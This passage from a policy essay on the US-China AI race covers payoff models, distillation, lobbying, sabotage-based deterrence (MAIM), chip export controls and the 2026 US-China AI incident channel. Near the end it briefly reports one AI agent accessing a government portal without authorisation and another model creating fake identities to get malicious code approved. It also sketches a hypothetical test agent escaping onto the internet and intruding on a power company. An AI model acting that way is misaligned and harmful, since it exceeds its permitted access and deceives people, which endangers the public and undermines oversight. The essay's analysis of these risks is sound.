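- racing: (6 + *v*)*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

Caution is better whenever *p* is greater than (1 + *v*)/3. With no lasting prize, *v* is 0, and a government needs to be a little more than 33 percent sure that its rival will be cautious. If *v* is 1, it needs to be more than 67 percent sure. Once *v* reaches 2, caution is never better, however sure the government is. With a prize of 5, *v* reaches 2 when the winner has a 40 percent chance of keeping the prize.

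The table leaves out the possibility that a racing country loses control of what it builds. Accounting for that risk means subtracting points wherever a country races. If the risk lowers a lone racer's score by more than 3 points, caution is again the best response to a cautious rival. Much of the argument about racing is therefore about how likely a lead is to last and how much harm a disaster would do, and nobody knows either.

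### How long a lead lasts

Arbel and Tokson think that leads in AI don't last long because know-how spreads quickly. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Employees change companies and take their knowledge with them. Competitors can also study a finished product. When DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made it.

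Arbel and Tokson's main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about how it worked, but the release showed that letting a model compute for longer before answering greatly improved its answers, so other companies knew the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson add that o1 shifted the contest from computing power, where the United States had a large advantage, towards algorithms, where Chinese researchers could compete. On this view, a leader that speeds up may also speed up its rivals.

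Britain had a similar experience with battleships. HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, was so much better than older ships that it made most of Britain's own large fleet outdated. Germany could then start building modern ships with a much smaller disadvantage. Britain still won the naval race, but it did so because it had the shipyards and money to outbuild Germany, rather than because of the original design.

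Know-how also spreads through distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

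It is uncertain how much of Chinese models' progress is due to distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an American official who considered it the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation works only while there is a stronger model to copy, so a company that relied on it entirely could stay close behind the leader but never get in front.

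Abiri gives a more general measure, by which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in the 13 months ending in February 2025. The figures come from a website where users compare chatbots' answers, and the period ends just after R1 appeared, when the gap was likely to look small. They are better evidence that Chinese chatbots had become good enough for most users than that the two countries' best models were equally capable.

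Arbel and Tokson's argument also has a gap. The evidence shows that know-how spreads too fast for the American lead to grow very large, but not that the lead disappears. By the time DeepSeek matched o1, OpenAI had already announced a better model, o3. The best Chinese models were still some months behind in late 2026, nearly two years after R1. American companies have held a short lead by repeatedly renewing it.

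Some technologies are also much harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that the leaders in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have stayed ahead for decades, because those products depend on factories, capital and skills that engineers learn on the job. They would accept an industrial policy that supported chips and electricity. But they reject the idea that a lead in AI models is so valuable that AI should be exempt from the weighing of costs and benefits that the government applies when it regulates drugs or cars.

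Winning the AI race seems unlikely to bring a lasting economic advantage. Social networks become more useful as more people join them, which protects the leading company, but AI models have little of this effect. Customers can switch to a cheaper model, and many care more about price, speed and reliability than about having the most intelligent one. A military advantage can be more serious while it lasts, but Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could make it permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. Officials should say so if this is what they mean by winning.

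### When a few months could be decisive

Past leads may be a poor guide to future ones if AI takes over AI research. A company whose models could design better models would improve faster, and each new model would speed up work on the next. Rendall and colleagues think that AI companies' use of AI agents to write code may be an early stage of this process.

They quote an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two researchers who study the long-term effects of AI, that continued scaling would probably produce "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade". At ten times the usual pace, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the old rate, and the gap would be larger if the pace was still accelerating. A rival might eventually catch up, but the leader could have used its advantage by then.

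Secrecy could also make the lead last longer. Rivals learned from o1 because OpenAI released it, and distillation requires access to a model's outputs. A company that kept its best model for its own research would give competitors much less to copy, but it would lose the income from selling the model and would still have to prevent espionage.

Arbel and Tokson reply that technological progress usually runs into diminishing returns. In current AI, each equal step of improvement takes a multiple of the computing power of the last one. They expect chips, factories and electricity to become the limits, and China is strong in some of these. China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, roughly a third of the American total, and not more than the entire American grid has, as they mistakenly write. Even so, such a large addition in one year supports their point that the United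 States might not win a contest over electricity.

Their reply is reasonable but not decisive. Diminishing returns could limit how far the process goes and still allow a rapid burst at the start, and a burst of a year or two might be enough for a military advantage. If there is even a modest chance of this, *v* in the payoff example could be large, because the prize would be much bigger than market share. This is the best argument for treating AI as a race, but the Action Plan does not make it, and Krishnan rejected its premise.

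The idea of a race to be won is also a poor argument for removing safeguards. Rendall and colleagues share Katzke and Futerman's fears of war and loss of control, and add that the United States might lose the race. A lead would help safety, because a country four months ahead could spend three of those months testing. But its companies would need a reason to stop and test, and under competitive pressure that reason would probably have to come from the government.

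Even if the competition is a race, modest rules may set the US back only a little. Under Trump's June 2026 order, the government can ask for up to 30 days to assess a model. Its developer can work on the next model in the meantime, so the delays don't accumulate across models. At worst, a four-month lead in released products becomes a three-month lead. Rivals also have to wait an extra month before they can distil the model.

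Abiri goes further and argues that regulation often speeds up innovation because clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies. Some companies do report this, but much of the research is about environmental rules, and a review he cites found that those rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. A small effect is enough to support his main argument that a temporary gain in speed is not worth a lasting loss of oversight. But the effect would not be small for every rule. A law that kept a new model off the market for a year would cause a delay three times as long as the American lead.

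### What the public thinks

The best-known experiment on this kind of message comes from *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe 2019), which surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. All respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more, while the others also read either a nationalist argument for staying ahead of China, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, or an appeal to common humanity. Respondents then said how much they agreed with investing more in military AI and with working hard to cooperate with China.

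On average, people weakly agreed with both. The two answers were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so people who wanted more military AI were not noticeably less likely to want cooperation. The messages had little effect, though only people who had read about the dangers of an arms race clearly preferred cooperation to investment.

The experiment can't show the effect of the word "race" by itself, since even the comparison group had read about an arms race. It also took place before most Americans had used a chatbot. But it doesn't support the idea that a nationalist message easily turns people against cooperation. The experiments with Zelensky's speeches also found mostly weak effects on policy views.

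In a more recent poll, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults directly about the trade-off between speed and safety. It conducted the poll in 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes technological competition with China. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. The question did not test whether mentioning China would change people's answers. Still, politicians who say the race requires fewer rules do not seem to be following public opinion.

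### How companies promoted the race

AI companies have promoted the idea of a race for years. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Scale AI, a data company, won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who ran the company, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the new president that America "must win the AI war".

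A Transformer article found that OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and use it to support every proposal. These include faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. The same article reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

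Companies and investors also used the argument against particular laws. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling voters that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. A group funded by Meta ran television and Facebook advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge, and the group's chief executive warned that uncoordinated state laws would help China surge ahead. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

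This shows that companies had an interest in the race argument and spent heavily on it, but not that they invented the competition or are insincere. Defence officials and national security commissions made similar arguments, and some executives probably believe them. The ten-year moratorium also failed in the Senate despite the spending. Transformer discloses that its own main funder also supported think tanks that influenced the Biden administration's chip controls.

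The companies disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, but Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

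## Deterrence and chip controls modelled on nuclear weapons

If a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive, each country has a reason to stop the other from getting one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a national strategy based on that idea, much of it drawn from nuclear history. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

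"Superintelligence Strategy" argues against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence on the grounds that rivals would respond with hostile measures. Under its plan, the great powers would deter each other from trying to dominate through AI. Governments would also keep dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and the United States would use AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces.

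### Mutual assured destruction and its AI version

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is a condition in which each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had missiles in submarines and underground silos, and neither could expect to destroy all of the other's missiles at once. Whichever country struck first would lose its own cities in retaliation. In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable.

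Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeds. Sabotage could range from covert interference with a project's computers to a military attack on its data centres. Since every government knows its own project is exposed, each should hold back.

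*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that the United States and China are already roughly in a position where each would sabotage the other's bid for AI dominance. It proposes ways to make this situation less dangerous. Governments would explain in advance which steps would provoke which responses, build data centres away from cities, and learn to tell threatening projects from ordinary commercial services. Later they might let inspectors into each other's data centres. Katzke and Futerman also expected China to sabotage an American project to build superintelligence, but they took this as a reason not to start one.

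Critics soon objected that AI lacks the features that made MAD work. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the parallel was a teaching aid. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens action beforehand, so they think critics should not judge MAIM by MAD's requirements. The distinction is fair, but it also means decades without nuclear war are not evidence that MAIM would work.

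A closer precedent is the history of attempts to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about joint action. They decided against it, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq then began a larger, secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. These cases suggest that states are reluctant to attack a strong rival's programme, and that a weaker rival may respond to an attack by continuing its programme in secret.

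### What deterrence would need

A government can only deter a project it knows about. Satellites can find the large data centres that frontier training needs. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this is not enough, because chips and buildings are poor measures of progress. A better algorithm could matter as much, and satellites could not see it. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, even though American intelligence had been following Chinese AI for years.

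Arnold also thinks progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to report, and that the number of laboratories will stretch intelligence agencies. At least a dozen in the United States alone are developing frontier models. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or they might miss a real bid. Either mistake would be dangerous. Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for AI incidents only in September 2026.

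Rivals also need to recognise when a project becomes intolerable. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too vague a threshold and propose "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. This is a better definition, but companies are automating their research gradually, and a data centre looks the same from outside whether people or AI systems are choosing the experiments.

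Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas recursion could begin inside a company without outsiders knowing. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are that this would take months or years.

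The threatened response must be credible and limited enough not to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that a major power could disrupt a frontier project today, since security at most AI companies is poor and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. It is less clear that a president would order an attack on property in a nuclear-armed country because of a computing project. Small covert actions are more credible than bombing, but a determined government could more easily withstand them.

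Barnett and Scher point out that AI projects would also need enough security to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing their models, but not so much that rival states could no longer monitor and interfere with them. The government-grade security Aschenbrenner wanted for American laboratories would make theft harder, but it would also make the laboratories harder to deter. Barnett and Scher think the danger of losing control of AI is lower under mutual sabotage than under an American national project, but that the danger of war is high under both.

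Hendrycks and Khoja say deterrence through sabotage does not require knowing who was responsible, because a government that fears losing its project may hold back whoever the saboteur would be. This fits badly with their argument that early acts of sabotage serve as a warning to a state that it has crossed a line. An unexplained failure in a data centre is not a clear warning, because engineers may take it for an accident or, if they suspect an attack, blame the wrong country.

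### How the threat weakens

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on detection. Suppose a government gives 0 points to holding back, 60 points to building superintelligence alone and −40 points to suffering sabotage. The 40 points stand for wasted money, other damage and the risk of a wider conflict. If the rival detects the project, its sabotage succeeds 80 percent of the time. With a chance of detection *d*, the average result of racing is:

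- 60(1 − 0.8*d*) − 40(0.8*d*) = 60 − 80*d*

| Chance of detection | Chance that sabotage stops the project | Average result of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | −12 |
| 75% | 60% | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | +20 |
| 25% | 20% | +40 |

The government holds back only if it thinks the chance of detection is above 75 percent. Better camouflage or more efficient training could bring the chance below that level even if the rival is just as willing to act.

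*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), argues that a state has little reason to give in to the threat, because it would then lose its AI programme, which is about what it would lose by ignoring the threat and suffering sabotage. In the example, this means removing the 40 points. Racing then yields 60 − 48*d*, which is 12 points even if detection is certain.

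A larger prize has a similar effect. If sole control of superintelligence is worth 200 points and sabotage still means a loss of 40, racing yields 200 − 192*d*, which is always more than 0. The threat is therefore weakest against a government that believes superintelligence would bring total dominance, and this belief is the premise of the strategy. A harsher threat could deter such a government, but it would be less credible.

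Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it fails to stop a project. A government that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which slows the project, and it may avoid the riskiest methods. If it continues anyway, its rivals learn something about its intentions. These benefits are real, but much smaller than the benefit of preventing a race.

### Vulnerability or resilience

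In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts the comparison with MAD more generally. He and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn a small lead into a very large one. Neither view has been tested, but a government could fear recursion without being sure it would happen.

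Rehman and colleagues also call the threat "unilateral and coercive" and warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power, and say the risk of war comes from superintelligence itself, whatever strategy governments adopt. They are right that a government might consider sabotage without having heard of MAIM, but a published doctrine that treats sabotage as normal could make an attack more likely. Their hope that international norms will become more accepting of sabotage suggests they expect this effect.

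Under mutual assured destruction (MAD) in the Cold War, cities were exposed but the weapons were protected. This made crises less dangerous, because a government that was sure its submarines would survive an attack could wait. The AI projects themselves are exposed under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), so a government that fears sabotage has a reason to act first.

RAND researchers, including two who wrote the commentary, have taken up the idea of protection. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry and proposes making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Their approach is easier to defend if AI advances gradually.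 If one country could gain the power to overwhelm every other, resilience might not be enough, and Hendrycks and Khoja would have the better case.

### Two nuclear precedents for controlling chips

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. The hardest part of building a nuclear bomb is getting enough fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Under their proposal, exporters would need licences, officials would track the chips, and the chips themselves could help confirm their location.

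People often confuse two kinds of control from nuclear history. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Washington and Moscow both supported, was meant to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in limiting the spread. It is the precedent for keeping chips from terrorists, the main purpose of the controls in *Superintelligence Strategy*. American chip controls are mostly directed at China, and their precedent is the Western effort to deny technology to the Soviet Union.

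The United States and its allies coordinated that effort through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work in Paris in 1950. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial products with military uses, and any member could block an exception. CoCom was not based on a treaty, so each government had to enforce the lists through its own laws.

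Enforcement of CoCom's export controls was uneven. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and a Norwegian firm supplied the machines' controllers. Soviet agencies also bought Western computers through front companies, and Soviet engineers copied IBM's designs. Soviet computing remained years behind the West's. CoCom probably contributed, but so did central planning, and it is hard to separate their effects.

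As computers improved, CoCom members allowed exports of older models while withholding the best. They dissolved the committee in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives no member a veto over another's exports and includes Russia, so the United States could not use it against China as it used CoCom against the Soviet bloc.

### The controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States, acting alone, restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, issued the rules, which also applied to foreign factories that used American technology. Shortly before, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States wanted as large a lead as possible. The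 Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the machinery, added their own controls in 2023.

The policy has changed direction several times since.

| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced chips and chip-making machines for China |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the limits to chips that Nvidia had weakened for China, such as the H800 |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
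| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce that rule |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales of the H200 to China case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote use of advanced chips and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The H200 is a powerful chip but an older design than Nvidia's best, so this part of Trump's policy resembled CoCom's practice of releasing older computers. The chips are made in Taiwan but had to pass through the United States on the way to China so that the U.S. government could collect a 25 percent tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

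Companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved about a quarter of them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that 150,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, though BIS had approved some buyers before the Pentagon listed them.

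Far fewer chips seem to have reached the mainland, because Beijing held them back. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in July as negligible. The first chips arrived in August, when China began to issue import licences case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

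Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

Two days later a new rule closed part of a large gap in the controls. Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide Chinese companies with computing above a set threshold. Exporters also generally need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,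 Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American.

The threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, based on Nvidia's published specifications. A Chinese company could therefore rent more than a third of the computing capacity that DeepSeek used to train V3 without triggering the rule.

Smuggling is the other gap. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had not acknowledged this before (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the law (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026) and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Nobody has published a reliable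 count of the smuggled chips, so it is hard to say how far they make up for the lack of legal ones.

### Amodei's comparison and Nvidia's answer

In January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, both in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He disputed the claim that America wins when the world runs on American technology, likening it to boasting that an American company had made the casings of North Korea's bombs.

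The comparison with nuclear weapons works as an argument about market share, because selling more of a product is not a victory if the product is dangerous in a rival's hands. But it assumes that chips are that dangerous. A nuclear weapon is a finished weapon, whereas a chip is an input to many things, most of them harmless. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes a closer comparison, with enriched uranium. Anyone who shares Amodei's forecast that AI will soon provide something like a country of geniuses in a data centre would consider even an input to it a grave matter. Anthropic would also benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

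Huang has the opposite commercial interest. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. Nvidia argues that Chinese developers who cannot buy its chips will write software for Chinese chips, which other countries may then buy too. It says continued sales would keep those developers dependent on American technology and pay for American research.

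Beijing's conduct in 2026 weakens this case. Washington offered the H200, and China limited imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. More generous licensing would probably not have kept Chinese companies tied to Nvidia for long. Huang could plausibly reply that Beijing became wary of relying on Nvidia because of earlier American controls, but removing the controls now would not undo that wariness. Each advanced chip that China does import also adds to the computing power available to Chinese laboratories.

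### How far chips resemble fissile material

Chips and fissile material are both physical, hard to make and possible to count. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing their circuits, though China is trying to build one. Because the supply chain is so concentrated, governments can apply controls at a few points, as they can at the small number of plants that enrich uranium.

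The comparison first fails on commercial use. The uranium in fuel for most nuclear power stations is less than 5 percent fissile, and bombs usually need about 90 percent, so an inspector can measure the difference. A company can use the same H200 chip to recommend videos, help design a drug or train a frontier model. BIS had to include an exception for commercial recommender systems in its November rule. Officials have to find out what customers are doing with their chips, which is much harder than counting the chips.

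Chips also have no equivalent to the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. That figure doesn't change much because it depends on physics, whereas better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of chips, as DeepSeek's efficient training of V3 showed. A threshold that BIS sets this year may therefore be too generous in two years, even if nobody smuggles anything.

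Chips are also easier to substitute. A bomb-maker without uranium or plutonium has nothing else to use, but an AI company can combine larger numbers of weaker chips, as Chessen and Martell pointed out, or buy Chinese ones. It can also rent chips abroad and use them over the internet, which is impossible with plutonium. These alternatives take more time, money or electricity, so controls can still slow a rival down, but they are much less likely to permanently prevent it from reaching a given level of AI.

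Delay may be worthwhile if a government uses the time well, and CoCom is a reasonable precedent for that limited aim. But chip controls work against the deterrence that Hendrycks and his colleagues want. If the controls widen the American lead, China has more reason to consider sabotage. They also push Chinese companies towards smuggled and domestic chips, which American officials find harder to count than licensed ones. American intelligence would then know less about the Chinese projects that deterrence requires it to monitor.

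## The US-China incident channel of September 2026 and the Cold War hotline

Governments that might sabotage each other's AI projects need a way to tell an accident from an attack. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people likened the channel to a Cold War "red telephone".

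### What the two governments announced

The published agreement on AI is three sentences long. On 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The dialogue's next exchange was to take place "by November 2026". The Chinese government published almost the same sentences the next day, but used "AI" throughout and said the exchange would take place "in November". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

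The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But the Chinese state news agency's announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), still used "artificial intelligence". Either Beijing had not accepted the new term or it did not think the agreement covered its own documents. An American warning about a "superintelligence incident" could therefore alarm a Chinese official who took the word in its older sense, AI that far exceeds human abilities.

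Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Five days before the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries warn each other when an AI incident was serious enough to threaten national security. The published sentences do not include that threshold.

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the US and Chinese governments both spoke of "strategic stability", but Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their statements and found that they meant different things by it.

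### What followed in Shenzhen

In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were still establishing the channel (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The reported results did not include an opening date for the channel or a list of incidents.

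They did include a pledge about military AI, which Bessent counted among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone choosing its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second. President Biden and Xi had made a narrower and clearer agreement in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

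Trump and Xi still disagreed about rules for AI. Trump promised APEC leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate it (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). Xi wanted AI to remain under human control and called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The dispute over chips also continued, since Washington tightened its controls on remote computing the same week. The two presidents planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

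### The hotline of 1963

In October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could not communicate directly. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a letter offering a way out of the crisis. The American embassy in Moscow received it in the late afternoon, and the last part reached Washington nearly twelve hours later. Before Kennedy replied, Khrushchev sent a second letter with harder terms. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, had to hand his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. On 28 October Khrushchev had Radio Moscow broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles, because the usual route was too slow.

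The economist Thomas Schelling and others had suggested a direct line before the crisis, but the delays persuaded both governments to build one. They signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963 and opened the link on 30 August.

The Cold War hotline used teleprinters, not a "red telephone", because typed messages gave translators time to work and leaders time to think. A cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and encrypted its messages with tapes of random characters, which the governments had exchanged through their embassies. Operators sent test messages every hour to check the equipment.

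Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Premier Alexei Kosygin wrote to President Johnson on the first morning. Defence secretary Robert McNamara later recalled that the American terminal was in the Pentagon and that he had to have the messages relayed to the White House. The leaders exchanged about twenty messages during the war. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack on Egypt. Kosygin passed this on to the Egyptian president.

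Leaders used the hotline again during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. It was less useful in December 1979, after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. President Carter used it to protest the invasion, and Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Those troops had just killed the Afghan president, and Carter said publicly that Brezhnev was not telling the truth.

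### What each channel needs

Such a channel is useful only if both governments recognise the same events as emergencies, the people at each end have authority to act, and the recipient has some reason to believe the message.

The AI agreement's lack of a definition is less damaging than critics might think, because the 1963 memorandum also lacked one and simply provided for use "in time of emergency". But the American and Soviet governments already had a good idea of what a nuclear emergency was, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. AI incidents are much more varied. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. During a British security test, an Anthropic model created fake identities to persuade people to approve malicious code. American and Chinese officials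 could reasonably disagree about whether either case warranted an urgent message.

The hotline connected two heads of government who could give orders to their armed forces. It is less clear who would answer an AI alert. Diplomats and science officials shaped the first US-China talks on AI, in 2024, but by May 2026 trade negotiators were the main coordinators, according to a Fudan University commentary citing Reuters. The negotiators meet often, which helps with routine talks, but they don't command armies or manage computer emergencies.

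The US-China record is also discouraging. The two countries agreed in 1997 on a secure telephone link between their leaders and have had a military hotline since 2008. Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, says that each side has 48 hours to respond on the military line and that American officials have complained of unanswered calls. After the United States shot down a suspected Chinese surveillance balloon in 2023, Beijing refused a call from the American defence secretary.

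Some Chinese officers have long worried that reliable crisis communication would make American patrols near China less risky, and therefore more frequent. Faulty equipment does not explain the refusal, and a better line would not remove this objection. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed in Washington to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which might do more than the AI channel to change the habit.

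### An invented incident

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can find weaknesses in computer networks. Someone configures the test badly, and the agent reaches the open internet and breaks into the control computers of a power company in southern China. The electricity is still on, but engineers there see an intruder working faster than a human could from rented servers in Singapore.

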